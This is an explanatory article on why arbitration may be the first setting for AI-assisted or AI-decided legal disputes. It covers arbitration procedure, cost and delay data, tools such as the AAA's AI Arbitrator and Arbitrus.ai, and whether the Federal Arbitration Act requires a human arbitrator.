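# Arbitration as an early setting for AI in deciding legal disputes

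## What arbitration is, and the argument that AI will be tried there first

Arbitration is a private way of deciding a legal dispute. Two sides agree, usually in a contract they signed before the dispute arose, that one or more arbitrators will decide it instead of a court, and that the decision, called an award, will bind them. Courts enforce awards and cancel them only on limited grounds. Many arbitrations run under the rules of an arbitral institution, an organisation that administers cases and often appoints the arbitrators. A leading one in the United States is the American Arbitration Association (AAA). ConsensusDocs (2024), a publisher of standard building contracts, calls it the oldest and most used provider of construction arbitration.

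Some lawyers and scholars expect artificial intelligence to help decide cases in arbitration before it does so in courts. Broyde and Mei, two legal scholars at Emory University, set out this view at length in *Don't Kill the Baby! The Case for AI in Arbitration* (2024). Their reasons depend on how an arbitration runs, which is easiest to see in a small case.

### A dispute over a roof

Suppose the owner of a small warehouse hires a roofing company. The new roof leaks, and the owner holds back the last $20,000 of the price. The roofer says another contractor's crew punctured the roof while installing an air-conditioning unit.

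The parties' contract determines where a dispute goes. The standard forms from ConsensusDocs offer a box for litigation and a box for arbitration. If the parties tick neither, they go to court. If they tick arbitration and name no rules, the rules of the American Arbitration Association (AAA) apply and the AAA runs the case. The clause the AAA recommends in its *Construction Dispute Resolution* covers any controversy arising out of the contract or its breach, and provides that a court may enter judgment on the award.

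The roofer opens the case by sending the American Arbitration Association (AAA) a demand for arbitration, a copy of the clause and a filing fee. The AAA has a fast-track procedure for construction claims between two parties, and it raised the limit on those claims from $100,000 to $150,000 in 2024, according to Cozen O'Connor's *AAA Updates Its Construction Industry Arbitration Rules and Mediation Procedures*. Under the schedule in the AAA's *Expedited/Fast Track Roadmap*, the AAA tells the owner about the claim and sets a deadline for an answer in the first 20 days. Over the next two weeks it sends both sides the names and résumés of five arbitrators from a roster that includes construction lawyers and people from the industry. If the two sides cannot agree on one, each may strike up to two names and rank the others. At least one name remains, because the parties can strike four at most,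 and the AAA uses the rankings to decide whom to invite.

The arbitrator meets the parties between day 35 and day 50, often by video, and sets a schedule. By default, the arbitrator decides a claim under $25,000 on written submissions alone, without a hearing. So the roofer sends the contract, invoices, dated photographs and messages from the site, and the owner sends a surveyor's report and a repair estimate. If the claim were larger, the parties would normally also present testimony at a hearing, which the arbitrator would have to close within 45 days of the first meeting.

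Then the arbitrator closes the record and has 14 days to issue the award. A standard award under this procedure need not give reasons, so the owner may learn only that he owes the roofer $14,000. The whole case takes about 135 days on the AAA's timetable. The arbitrator's flat fee was $1,750 in 2024, on top of the filing fees.

If the contract had sent the dispute to court, the state would have supplied the judge, the public could have read most of the file, and the loser could have appealed by arguing that the judge got the law wrong. In arbitration, the parties pay for the decision-maker and have a say in who it is, outsiders seldom see the papers, and an error of law is rarely enough to undo the result. A mediator helps the two sides look for terms that each can accept but, unlike a judge or an arbitrator, cannot impose them. The AAA allows mediation at any time before the award, so the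 owner and the roofer could settle for $12,000 on day 100 without anyone ruling on who caused the leak.

### The law behind the award, and the kinds of arbitration

If the owner loses and does not pay, the roofer needs a court. The main US statute here is the Federal Arbitration Act (FAA), passed in 1925 and now in the U.S. Code's *Title 9—Arbitration* (2024). Section 2 makes a written arbitration clause "valid, irrevocable, and enforceable", subject to the defences that would defeat any contract, such as fraud. If one side sues in federal court anyway, section 3 requires the judge to halt the lawsuit when the other side asks. If one side ignores the arbitration, section 4 lets the other get a court order to arbitrate. Under section 9, U.S. Code (2024), if the parties agreed that a court may enter judgment on the award, as the AAA's clause provides, either has one year to ask the court to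 confirm it. The court does not rehear the dispute, and must confirm the award unless it vacates, modifies or corrects it on grounds that the Act lists.

The New York Convention serves a similar purpose between countries. UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for trade law, dates the Convention, formally the Convention on the Recognition and Enforcement of Foreign Arbitral Awards, to 10 June 1958. Courts in the member states must respect agreements to arbitrate and enforce awards made abroad, with few exceptions. The list of *Contracting States* on the Convention's reference website has 172 parties. A German supplier that wins an award in Paris can therefore seek enforcement in Brazil, where the customer keeps its money, without arguing the dispute again. Paris in this example is the seat, the place whose arbitration law governs the proceeding and whose courts can set the award aside.

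The roofer's case is a commercial arbitration between two businesses. Such cases range from this size to a $514 million claim, the AAA's largest in construction in 2025. International arbitration is mostly commercial arbitration between parties from different countries, and it depends on the New York Convention.

In consumer arbitration, an individual faces a company that wrote the contract. A bank's customer, for example, accepts the arbitration clause as part of a standard form and seldom bargains over it. Employment arbitration often starts in the same way, with a clause among the papers that a new employee signs. Congress has exempted the employment contracts of seamen, railway workers and certain other transport workers from the FAA, and since March 2022 it has let people who allege sexual assault or harassment at work go to court even if they signed a clause. Labour arbitration differs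 from employment arbitration in that a union and an employer set it up in a collective agreement, and the union usually brings the worker's grievance. It is governed by section 301 of the Labor Management Relations Act, and Broyde and Mei note that courts look into these agreements even less than they do those under the FAA.

### Five levels of AI use

"AI in arbitration" can mean anything from booking a video call to deciding who pays for the roof. It helps to separate five levels.

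Level 1 is clerical work. In 2022, before ChatGPT, Bakst, Harden and colleagues listed scheduling, transcription and translation among the tasks that lawyers already gave to AI tools, in *Artificial Intelligence and Arbitration*. The writers, four lawyers from the firm Covington & Burling and an independent arbitrator, add that people often still have to check the transcripts and translations.

Level 2 is search and summary. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) used AI to summarise and index a 300-page arbitration award that would have taken a lawyer most of a day and a half just to read. Level 2 also includes legal research, where newer tools let a lawyer type a question in ordinary language instead of stringing together search terms and guessing at every synonym.

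At level 3, AI analyses the issues by sorting the submissions into the points in dispute or estimating how each might come out. In March 2026 the AAA announced a "Resolution Simulator", which gives parties non-binding assessments of the likely outcome, according to the National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026). The roofer could use such a forecast to decide whether $20,000 was worth disputing.

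At level 4, AI drafts or recommends the award. The leading example is the AAA's AI Arbitrator, which is available for documents-only construction cases. In *AI Arbitration*, Gorer (2026) says the system extracts the issues, summarises the case and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews before issuing the final decision.

Level 5 is a decision by AI alone. Oliver Roberts, a lawyer who co-founded a legal AI company, described how this might work in Bloomberg Government's *AI-Fueled Alternative Dispute Resolution Is Law's Next Frontier* (2024). Each party uploads its claims and facts to a platform. An AI agent questions the claimant, researches precedents and builds the strongest case it can, while a second agent does the same for the defendant. A third system then rules, perhaps within minutes. Roberts thought such a court was still years away because the models of the time hallucinated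 (presented false content, such as nonexistent court cases, as true) and could not handle a complex legal matter from start to finish.

The first four levels are all decision support, meaning a human makes and signs the decision, no matter how much of the text came from software.

### The argument

Broyde and Mei call arbitration a "testing ground" for AI in the judicial system. Their argument, with what others have added to it, has five premises.

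1. Arbitration has a cost and delay problem that AI can reduce. Businesses took up arbitration partly to escape the expense of court, but it has since acquired long exchanges of documents, sworn questioning of witnesses before the hearing, and preliminary motions. Lawyers call this drift judicialisation. Broyde and Mei quote a company's general counsel who complained in 2004 that litigators "run it exactly like a piece of litigation". They estimate that AI could save an individual about $4,625 in a consumer case with a one-day video hearing. The sum consists of a $225 filing fee, $1,400 for case management, a $500 hearing fee and $2,500 for the arbitrator, although by their own account the business owes the hearing fee.

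2. Parties and arbitrators may lawfully change the procedure themselves, so no legislature has to act first. Broyde and Mei rely on the FAA's command that courts enforce arbitration agreements as written, and on a remark by Judge Richard Posner in 1994 that, short of trial by battle or ordeal, "parties can stipulate whatever procedures they want". Parties already use that freedom in odd ways. In baseball arbitration each side names a figure and the arbitrator must pick one of the two. If they can agree to that, the reasoning goes, they can agree to software. Broyde and Mei add that arbitration has to meet a lower standard of fairness than a court does, and that third parties have no business forbidding what informed adults have chosen.

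3. Privacy makes a trial less risky. A court that experimented with AI would do so in public, on people who had not picked the forum. An arbitral institution can start with a few willing parties and keep their trade secrets out of view, and a failure harms fewer people. Broyde and Mei speak of a controlled experiment in a "more contained and manageable environment".

4. Finality makes results stick. Because courts do not rehear the merits, an award that an arbitrator prepared with AI should end the dispute instead of opening years of appeals about the software. If courts routinely reopened such awards, the tool would save nobody money and would soon have no users.

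5. Lessons from arbitration carry over to courts. Here judicialisation, the complaint in the first premise, becomes an advantage: arbitrators now rule on their own jurisdiction and supervise the exchange of evidence much as judges do, so a method that works for them has a fair chance of working for a judge. Broyde and Mei compare the colonies of Rhode Island and Pennsylvania, which practised religious freedom before the US Constitution protected it. They also expect the early cases to yield data for comparing AI with human arbitrators.

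Broyde and Mei conclude that AI will help decide cases in arbitration first, and that it should. In supporting this conclusion, they put most of their effort into the second premise. They mention privacy and "relative finality" mainly in a list of advantages that drew disputes away from the courts, along with cost, speed and expert decision-makers. They leave the reader to work out much of the connection with AI.

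Others made parts of this case earlier or have extended it since. Bakst and colleagues wrote in 2022 that arbitration's basis in contract left it uniquely placed to take advantage of legal innovations. Many construction contracts call for a decision on what is "fair and reasonable". In a 2026 commentary, the consulting firm Alvarez & Marsal predicts that courts should in time honour clauses that expressly entrust such judgments to AI-assisted decision-making.

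The American Arbitration Association published its own version of this argument on 1 May 2026 in *The AI Arbitrator*, an essay that calls the association's tool a worthwhile and necessary experiment. The association has an obvious interest in the matter, but the essay is modest about what AI can do. Its writer does not know whether AI can yet decide any type of arbitral dispute, and sees no way to find out except by trying. The safeguards are that both parties must opt in, that the cases will tend to be small and simple, and that without live witnesses nobody has to judge who is telling the truth. One objection is that the human arbitrator will just approve whatever the software drafts. The writer hopes that arbitrators who know they are part of an important experiment will check with extra care.

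The essay relies most on the fifth premise. Courts have long queues of small, straightforward cases waiting for human judges. Parties could skip the queue by choosing an AI judge, but only once someone has shown that such judges get the right result. The writer thinks arbitration could provide that proof.

The AAA and the two scholars defend different practices, however. The AAA's tool is at level 4, with a human who answers for the award. Broyde and Mei also defend level 5. They argue that AI may be the arbitrator if both sides agree by contract, and they do not regard the lack of a human in that role as a defect.

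Roberts makes a similar forecast for a different reason. He names local governments and developing countries as possible early users of AI courts, but thinks large companies will most likely come first, "and, by extension, unwitting consumers". Such companies already put arbitration clauses in their consumer contracts, and they have a strong financial incentive to make the arbitration cheaper. The company would write the software into its standard contract, so consumers would not have to want it, as both businesses would in the roofer's case.

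## Cost, speed and the growth of court-like procedure

The first premise of the argument is that arbitration has become slow and expensive and that AI can help. Arbitral institutions publish fairly good figures on how long cases take, but less information on what they cost. Estimating the possible saving requires knowing how much of the bill goes to the arbitrator, because software that helps an arbitrator write an award mainly reduces that part.

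### How long arbitration takes

*How Arbitration and Mediation Can Help Resolve Commercial Disputes*, published by the AAA, gives a median time to award of 18.7 months for business claims of $1 million or more that closed in 2025. That is a little over half the median time to trial it gives for the US federal district courts, 34.1 months. The AAA's homepage, *The World's Leading Provider of Dispute Solutions*, advertises a bigger advantage, "3x faster" on average. Smaller claims may account for the difference. The AAA's *2024 B2B Dispute Resolution Infographic* (2025) gives 2024 medians of 5.1 months for claims up to $100,000 and 9.1 months for claims between $100,000 and $1 million.

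Disputes between companies from different countries tend to take longer. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC, 2026), which runs one of the main institutions for such cases, reported a median of 23 months and an average of 27 for arbitrations that ended in a final award in 2025. Both were a month higher than the figures the law firm HSF Kramer (2025) gave for 2024. Another firm, Faegre Drinker, put the 2024 median at 21.5 months for the AAA's international division and 20 months for the London Court of International Arbitration. Some institutions are much quicker. The Milan Chamber of Arbitration's *Beyond Judgements. Toward solutions* gives an average of 11.9 months for ordinary cases in 2025.

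The comparison with courts is rough. The federal figure covers only lawsuits that reached trial, which few do, and it includes civil cases of every kind and size, while the AAA's 18.7 months covers only large business claims. The comparison is also unfair to arbitration in one respect, because a judgment and possibly an appeal still follow a trial, while an award usually ends the dispute.

Both sides of the comparison leave out settlements. According to the AAA's *Commercial Dispute Resolution*, 52% of its business cases settled before an award in 2025. The ICC counted 346 withdrawn cases and 444 final awards that year. Its durations also include any time for which the parties agreed to suspend the case. Business cases are a small part of the AAA's work, making up almost 12,000 of its 580,000 filings in 2025, according to its *2025 Annual Report and Financial Statements*. *Is the End Nigh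 Again?* (Gerbay, 2014) pointed out that hardly any data exist on arbitrations that parties run without an institution.

Most of this time goes on choosing arbitrators, exchanging documents and submissions, and preparing for the hearing, so an AI drafting tool could remove only a small part of it when awards are on time. The ICC expects a tribunal of three to submit its draft award within three months of the last hearing or submission, and a sole arbitrator within two. Only about half of the draft final awards in ordinary cases arrived on time in 2025, and 38 were more than three months late. Parties who have already made their last argument can do nothing about this delay. But if a tribunal that kept to the three months could instead write the award instantly, it would shorten a 23-month case by only 13%. In the AAA's fast-track schedule for the roofer's dispute, the arbitrator has 14 days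 out of about 135 to issue the award, or roughly 10%.

### How arbitration came to resemble litigation

Judicialisation, the drift towards court-like procedure, explains much of that earlier time. Thomas Stipanowich, a law professor at Pepperdine University, described it in *Arbitration: The "New Litigation"* (2010). By then, he wrote, people described arbitration much as they described a trial, as formal, costly, time-consuming and full of aggressive advocacy. In *Is Arbitration the "New Litigation"?* (2011), he quoted a West Coast company lawyer who had recommended arbitration to business colleagues and found them "accusing us of false advertising". In 2007 the American Institute of Architects decided to remove the clause requiring binding arbitration from its widely used construction contracts, and Stipanowich suspected that similar disappointment was behind the decision.

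Stipanowich traces the trouble to the contract, whose drafters paste in a standard arbitration clause without discussing what sort of procedure they want. The clause leaves nearly everything open, so the lawyers and arbitrators settle the procedure later, when the two sides are already in dispute.

The stakes have also grown. Companies now put arbitration clauses in almost every kind of contract, so many disputes that would once have been major lawsuits go to arbitration instead. New ICC cases in 2025 involved just over $50 million on average, though the median was $5 million. If spending another $200,000 on a document search raises a company's chance of winning a $50 million claim by even half a percentage point, the search adds $250,000 to the claim's expected value and is worth paying for. The other side can make the same calculation. Both sides have further reason to spend because there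 is no appeal on the merits, so neither will get a second chance to present its evidence.

Companies usually hand such disputes to trial lawyers, who bring their courtroom habits. The most expensive is discovery, in which each side in an American lawsuit can demand documents and sworn testimony from the other before trial. Stipanowich estimated that discovery makes up as much as 90% of the cost of litigation. Arbitration rules seldom require anything so broad, but lawyers ask for it anyway, and they file motions and objections as they would in court. When the AAA surveyed arbitrators on how to make cases more efficient, they most often suggested limiting discovery, according to The Indiana Lawyer's *Discovery, motions, parties most common delays in ADR*.

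Arbitrators have the power to limit evidence and document requests. Many hesitate to use it because refusing to hear material evidence is one of the few grounds on which a US court may vacate an award, while hearing too much evidence is not a ground. Allowing another round of documents delays the parties by several weeks but has no downside for the arbitrator, whereas refusing it gives the losing party an argument to use in court. Lawyers call the resulting caution "due process paranoia".

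Lawyers and arbitrators disagree about who is more at fault. In the *2025 International Arbitration Survey*, by the law firm White & Case and Queen Mary University of London, 24% of respondents chose adversarial conduct by lawyers as the behaviour that most harmed efficiency, 23% chose arbitrators' failure to manage cases actively, and 22% chose "over-lawyering", such as overlong submissions. Arbitrators were the most critical of over-lawyering, which 35% of them chose. Lawyers were more inclined to blame passive arbitrators. In interviews, people from both groups called for arbitrators to be more decisive and courageous.

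AI does little to address these causes. A tool that reads 10,000 pages overnight does not make it safer for an arbitrator to exclude them. It may even remove a good reason to exclude them, since the arbitrator can no longer object that nobody has time to read them.

Some scholars doubt that court-like procedure is a defect. Trakman and Montgomery, in *The 'Judicialization' of International Commercial Arbitration* (2017), accept that arbitration should be affordable and quick, but argue that the pursuit of speed should not undermine carefully reasoned awards. In *The Arbitration-Litigation Paradox* (2019), Pamela Bookman makes a related point about the US Supreme Court, which describes arbitration as informal, speedy and efficient, the opposite of a lawsuit. Yet some parties choose features of a lawsuit, for example by writing a clause that lets a judge review the award afresh. Bookman contends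 that when respect for the parties' choice conflicts with the Court's dislike of litigation, the Court acts on its dislike.

Gerbay questioned the evidence for judicialisation. He wrote that users' unhappiness about cost and delay was well documented, but that few people had studied whether procedure had become more court-like or how that affected arbitration's appeal. He began with a company lawyer who believed international arbitration was close to extinction. Eleven years later, the ICC ended 2025 with a record 1,869 pending cases. Companies with large disputes evidently still find the process worth its price, and many probably want the documents, expert evidence and full reasons it provides.

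For smaller claims, such as one for $400,000, the ICC has an expedited procedure that does not require AI. It applies automatically to disputes of up to $3 million under most recent contracts, and up to $4 million if the parties signed the arbitration agreement on or after 1 June 2026. One arbitrator normally decides the case, and the award is due within six months of the first case management conference. In 2025, 84 of 130 final awards under this procedure came out on or around the deadline.

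The saving comes largely from leaving steps out. According to a summary of the ICC's records for 2017 to 2024 on the legal site Mondaq, only 96 of the 461 expedited cases that reached a final award had a document production phase and only 26 had expert evidence, though 251 had hearings. The cases were smaller than most, so they would have been quicker under any rules, and the six months do not include the roughly three months it took on average to appoint the arbitrator. Even so, a business that wants a fast decision can save much of the time by agreeing to leave out some of these steps.

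### Where the money goes

Each party to an arbitration pays for its own lawyers, experts and witnesses, and the parties also pay the arbitrators and the institution that runs the case. Institutions can report the fees they handle, but not what each side spends on its own lawyers, which is usually the largest cost in a big case.

The AAA's *2024 ICDR Dispute Resolution Infographic* (2025) reports median tribunal fees of $139,080 for international claims of $1 million or more that reached an award. If those fees are 15% of the total cost, with 2% going to the institution and 83% to the parties' own costs, the whole case costs about $927,000. If AI halved the tribunal's fees, the parties would save about $69,500, or 7.5% of the total.

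The arbitrator's fee can be a much larger share of the total in a small case decided on documents. In the roof dispute, the arbitrator charged a flat fee of $1,750. Suppose the institution charges $1,250, the owner pays $1,500 for the surveyor's report and the repair estimate, and both sides write their own submissions. The total is $4,500, and halving the arbitrator's fee saves 19%. If each side also hires a lawyer for $4,000, the saving falls to 7%, about the same as in the large case. In the table below, only the arbitrators' fees are real, and the other amounts are assumptions.

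| | Large international case | Roof dispute, no lawyers | Roof dispute, a lawyer on each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parties' own costs | $770,000 | $1,500 | $9,500 |
| Arbitrators' fees | $139,000 | $1,750 | $1,750 |
| Institution's fees | $18,500 | $1,250 | $1,250 |
| Total | $927,500 | $4,500 | $12,500 |
| Arbitrators' share | 15% | 39% | 14% |
| Saving if arbitrators' fees halve | 7.5% | 19% | 7% |

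Whether the parties have lawyers therefore matters most. The size of the claim matters mainly because people with small claims are more likely not to have one. Broyde and Mei's estimate that AI could save $4,625 in a consumer case shows the same pattern. The estimate includes no lawyers' fees, and more than half of it is the arbitrator's pay.

In a large case, AI would save more by reducing what the parties spend on lawyers and experts than by reducing the arbitrators' fees. A 10% cut in the parties' spending would lower the total cost by 8.3%, more than halving the arbitrators' fees would. AI is well suited to much of the parties' work, such as searching thousands of emails, building a chronology and summarising witness statements. In the White & Case survey, 54% of respondents chose saving time for parties and their lawyers as a driver of AI use, compared with 36% who chose saving time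 for arbitrators.

But a lawyer preparing for trial can use the same tools on the same emails, and may save more in an American court, where discovery is usually broader than in arbitration. Cheaper legal work is therefore a reason to expect AI in disputes generally, but a weak reason to expect it in arbitration first. The two settings differ in who pays the decision-maker. Taxpayers pay most of the cost of a judge, so litigants gain little when a judge saves an hour, except perhaps a shorter wait. The parties to an arbitration pay for the arbitrator's time themselves, so they pay less if the arbitrator passes the saving on. An arbitrator on a fixed fee has no obvious reason to do so unless the institution lowers the fee.

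AI could also make arbitration more expensive. In the large case above, a rise of a little over 9% in the parties' own spending would cancel out the savings from halving the arbitrators' fees. Longer filings could easily cause such a rise. With AI, a lawyer can add a tenth argument to a submission at almost no cost, but the other side has to pay someone to answer it and the arbitrator has to address it in the award. Arbitrators who already complain of over-lawyering would then need AI themselves to keep up with the AI-written filings.

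Parties may also spend money on new tools. Alvarez & Marsal suggests that companies could build "shadow" models that imitate the AAA's AI Arbitrator and test their arguments on them before submitting them. The firm warns that this would favour the side with the better tools, and the other side might feel obliged to match them.

Lawyers may also argue about the AI itself. One person the Queen Mary researchers interviewed expected objections to its use to add a new layer of procedure. By mid-2026, experts were linking AI to a rise in challenges to awards, according to Law360's *3 Int'l Arbitration Trends To Watch* (2026). In the roof dispute, halving the arbitrator's fee saves $875, which would be used up if a lawyer spent a few hours objecting to the use of AI.

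### What users say they want

The survey by White & Case and Queen Mary is the largest recent source on what people in international arbitration think. Between October and December 2024, 2,402 people completed the questionnaire, and the researchers interviewed 117 people between October 2024 and March 2025. White & Case has a large arbitration practice, and most of the respondents also earn their living in the field. Private lawyers made up 35%, arbitrators 17%, people who split their time equally between those roles 14%, and staff of arbitral institutions 9%. Only 10% were in-house lawyers for companies or governments, the group closest to being arbitration's customers. Unsurprisingly, 87% of the respondents preferred arbitration for cross-border disputes, alone or combined with methods such as mediation.

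Their answers on speed are more useful, because many of them had tried the alternatives. Asked to pick up to three options that would most improve efficiency, half chose expedited procedures and 49% chose procedures for throwing out hopeless claims early. Over the previous five years, 36% had used arbitration decided on paper without a hearing. Of those, 82% found it more efficient than the standard process and 75% would use it again.

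Interviewees liked the paper-only approach for simpler disputes without witnesses, and said it was already normal in shipping. Many thought it unsuitable for construction, where the AAA chose to start with its AI Arbitrator. Their view may be compatible with the AAA's choice, because an international lawyer probably pictures a construction case as a dispute over a power station with several experts on each side, while the AAA's tool is meant for disputes that the parties agree to submit on documents.

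On AI, the respondents were more confident about speed than about money. Within five years, 48% expected it to make arbitration faster, but only 25% expected it to make arbitration cheaper, and 9% thought costs would rise. The survey also asked which tasks an arbitrator could properly use AI for, on the assumption that the tribunal would supervise the process and review the output:

| Task | Respondents who found it appropriate |
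|---|---|
| Calculating damages, costs and interest | 77% |
| Summarising submissions or evidence | 66% |
| Drafting the procedural parts of awards and orders | 60% |
| Assessing the merits or accuracy of submissions or evidence | 31% |
| Drafting the reasoning of awards and decisions | 23% |

Most respondents accepted AI for search and summary (level 2) but rejected it for drafting the award (level 4), even with a human checking the draft. Their confidence about damages may be misplaced. All the damages experts interviewed had serious reservations, because nobody could check the method or assumptions behind the tool's figure.

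These answers date from late 2024. AI models have improved a great deal since then, though arbitrators' habits may have changed less. In January 2026 the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, described a survey in which 12 of the 15 arbitrators who replied said they did not use AI at all in their work as neutrals. One said he used it to summarise testimony or long exhibits, and none reported using it to draft awards. The sample is far too small to represent the profession, and arbitrators who use AI to write awards have reasons not to disclose it.

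In a newer study published on 23 September 2026, the AAA and the legal research company Jus Mundi found that arbitration professionals who regularly use AI trust it significantly more than those who do not. The AAA announced the result as *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026), but a comparison between users and non-users cannot establish that experience increases trust. People who already trusted AI were more likely to start using it, and those who were disappointed by it may have stopped. Both sponsors also offer AI products to arbitration professionals.

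## Who controls the procedure, and whether the arbitrator must be human

The two businesses in the roof dispute can agree to let the arbitrator use software to sort the exhibits, and if they haven't agreed either way, the arbitrator can usually decide alone. No legislation is needed. This freedom is the second premise of the case for trying AI in arbitration first. The premise is largely sound for tools that help a human arbitrator, but much less secure for AI that decides alone. Scholars disagree about whether the Federal Arbitration Act (FAA) requires courts to enforce such a decision, and some countries require a human arbitrator.

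### The order of authority

The procedure in an arbitration comes from four sources. The mandatory law of the seat ranks highest, because the parties cannot change it by contract. The parties' agreement ranks second, and the rules of the institution they chose rank third. The arbitrator has discretion over anything these leave open.

The UNCITRAL Model Law on International Commercial Arbitration, which many countries have used as a template for their own statutes, sets out most of this order in two articles. Article 19 lets the parties agree on the procedure, within the limits of the Law. If they do not agree, the tribunal may run the case as it thinks appropriate, including deciding which evidence to admit and how much weight to give it. The main limit, in Article 18, is that the tribunal must treat the parties equally and give each a full opportunity to present its case.

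An institution's rules bind the parties because the parties named them in their contract, so a specific promise in that contract usually overrides a general rule. If the roofer's contract guarantees a hearing, the roofer can insist on one even if the institution decides cases on documents by default.

An institution can also restrict changes to its procedures. Fortuna Arbitration (2025), the company behind an AI arbitrator called Arbitrus.ai, bars parties from modifying its procedures without its express written consent, even if both sides want the change. It also reserves the sole right to interpret its rules. Two businesses that accept these terms are choosing to give the company most of their control over the procedure.

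A US federal judge has far less freedom over procedure than an arbitrator. The Federal Rules of Civil Procedure apply to every civil case, and an amendment must pass through drafting committees, public comment and the Supreme Court, after which Congress can still block it. After a trial without a jury, the judge must state findings of fact and conclusions of law, whereas an arbitrator may often issue an award without giving reasons. The difference is small for clerical work and search, because judges control their own schedules and can use research software without amending any rule. It matters most when the parties want to change who decides. Even if both litigants would prefer a computer, they cannot choose one, because the judge's power comes from a public office they don't control.

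### Three ways to bring AI in

The most direct way to bring AI into an arbitration is to provide for it in the contract. Fortuna Arbitration offers a model clause under which the arbitration will use "Arbitrus.ai or other AI systems" that the company owns, licenses or operates. Businesses without such a clause can still agree to use AI after a dispute breaks out, but by then each will be wondering which side the software is likely to favour.

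A clause of this kind lets the company choose which model decides the case. *We Built Judge.ai. And You Should Buy It* (Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren, 2025), the paper that introduced Arbitrus.ai, explained that the product ran on several language models, from GPT-4o to Llama 3.1 70B, and that these could change with the price of using them. Parties who named Arbitrus.ai in 2025 did not know which model would decide their case in 2027. Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI* treats choosing the model as a new version of the old task of choosing an arbitrator. It reports tests of the choice of model on real disputes from Lemon, a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange.

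An institution can also change its rules. Many apply the version in force when a case begins, so a company that signed a clause in 2020 may be bound by rules from 2026. Few people would object to a new rule on AI transcripts, but if a new rule replaced human arbitrators, the losing party could argue that it had never agreed to that. When the ICC raised the limit for its expedited procedure, it avoided a similar objection by applying the new limit only to arbitration agreements signed after the change. The AAA avoids it by making its AI Arbitrator opt-in.

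The third route is a procedural order, which arbitrators typically issue after their first meeting with the parties. In the roof dispute, the arbitrator could use the order to name a tool, confine it to indexing and summarising the exhibits, and give each side a week to object. Both sides could then see the summary and correct it. None of this needs a new clause or institutional rule. But the arbitrator could not use the order to delegate the decision to someone else, because the parties chose this arbitrator to make it. Lawyers disagree about how much help from software counts as delegating the decision.

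### What the parties cannot agree away

Countries that follow the Model Law generally treat equal treatment and the right to present a case as mandatory. US law requires less. Broyde and Mei point out that the FAA does not contain the words "fair" or "fairness". US courts look at whether the losing party had notice and a chance to take part, and whether the arbitrator refused to hear relevant evidence.

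Two decisions that Broyde and Mei cite show roughly when courts accept limits on hearings in arbitration. In 1987 the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit accepted an arbitration without an oral hearing because nothing in the evidence called for one. Ten years later the Second Circuit cancelled an award because the arbitrators had refused to postpone hearings until a material witness could testify.

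By that standard, a decision by software on written evidence is not unfair merely because nobody spoke. But the software could unintentionally leave out evidence. Suppose the roofer uploads 40 photographs and the owner uploads a two-hour video of the leak, and the system can read the photographs but only a transcript of the video. It would then decide without the owner's best evidence. Broyde and Mei argue that an AI arbitrator is incapable of misconduct such as refusing to consider evidence. They may be right that software has no bad motives, but a party whose evidence was never processed has much the same complaint as one whose evidence an arbitrator refused to consider.

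A party cannot buy a private forecast of the ruling from a human arbitrator before filing a case, but software can produce one cheaply, which creates a new problem for equal treatment. Fortuna Arbitration reserves the right to sell such forecasts to one or both parties before the case begins. A party that buys one does not have to tell the other side, and under the rules each party presumes that its opponent has bought one.

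A company with hundreds of similar contracts could submit the same facts with different arguments and file only the version that scored best. The other side could do the same, but a business with one dispute has less reason to pay for it. Gandall and colleagues wrote that the product did not yet issue rulings in advance because a court might regard them as "partiality", for which the FAA lets it cancel an award. They called the question unresolved. A later version of the arbitration company's rules provided for the forecasts anyway and described them as probabilities instead of rulings.

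Under the same rules, the parties waive any claim that the use of AI is unconscionable, meaning too unfair for a court to enforce. A court probably would not honour this waiver in every case, because the FAA preserves the defences that can defeat any contract, including unconscionability.

### Does "arbitration" require a person?

The FAA applies to agreements to settle a dispute "by arbitration", but Congress did not define "arbitration". Horton (2024), in *Forced Robot Arbitration*, argues that in 1925 the word meant a process in which a person decides, so the Act does not cover a decision by AI alone.

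Courts regularly apply old statutes to new inventions, so Horton, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, rejects the argument that the Act cannot cover AI because nobody in 1925 had imagined it, though he reaches the same conclusion. A federal appeals court once observed that if statutes covered only what people had imagined when they were passed, a 1925 law on "news media" could not apply to television. In 2020 the Supreme Court held that a 1964 ban on discrimination "because of sex" protects gay and transgender workers, although few people expected that in 1964. A statute's reach depends on what its words meant to an ordinary reader when it was passed.

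Horton looks for that meaning in dictionaries. The 1910 edition of *Black's Law Dictionary* defined arbitration as the determination of a matter "by one or more unofficial persons, chosen by the parties". Three other dictionaries of the period also referred to persons. "Person" then meant a human being as opposed to a thing, and the nearest word for AI was "machine", which meant a mechanical contrivance.

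Horton then looks at the rest of the Act. Section 5 has the court appoint an arbitrator if the parties have not picked one or theirs cannot serve, with the same powers "as if he or they" had been named in the contract. In 2022, a federal appeals court relied on similar wording in the Patent Act, which has inventors swear an oath about "himself or herself", when it held that an AI system cannot be an inventor. Section 10 lets a court cancel an award for "evident partiality or corruption in the arbitrators", and Horton thinks machines are incapable of either.

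Horton finds less support in the history of the Act, which he concludes supports both sides. Congress wanted to spare businesses the cost and delay of litigation, which, if anything, favours AI. But one witness told Congress that arbitration sends a dispute "to a man who is familiar with the subject", and the Act's drafter praised decisions that matched the standards of the business world. Horton argues that algorithms decide only from precedent and so cannot weigh a trade's unwritten customs. That was a fair description of the older prediction tools he discusses, but a current language model can take account of those customs if someone describes them to it.

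If Horton is right, federal law does not make AI arbitration illegal but no longer requires its enforcement, so each state decides for itself. At first the effect might be close to a national ban, because state statutes also use the word "arbitration", and about twenty states have adopted a uniform act that defines an arbitrator as "an individual". A state that wanted AI arbitrators would have to pass a law to allow them, though some newer statutes may already do so, because by 1990 *Black's* had replaced "person" in its definition with "a neutral third party".

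Horton likes this result. A federal ban would stop two equally powerful businesses from using a process they both want. But if the FAA applied in full, states could do little to restrict AI arbitration, because the Supreme Court has held that the Act overrides state laws hostile to arbitration. He would rather start "with the valve closed" and let individual states allow AI arbitration.

Horton's argument is weak in its treatment of companies. He accepts that a law firm or an accounting firm may be an arbitrator, since federal law in 1925 counted corporations as persons. But a corporation is not a "he" in any ordinary sense, so the pronoun in section 5 cannot show that an arbitrator must be human. And if an accounting firm may serve, Fortuna Arbitration, Inc. could presumably serve too, and use software to decide cases. Horton's discussion of mixed systems offers a possible answer, which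 is to require "meaningful input" from a human. That requirement is sensible, but it is hard to find in the Act's wording if a company already counts as a person.

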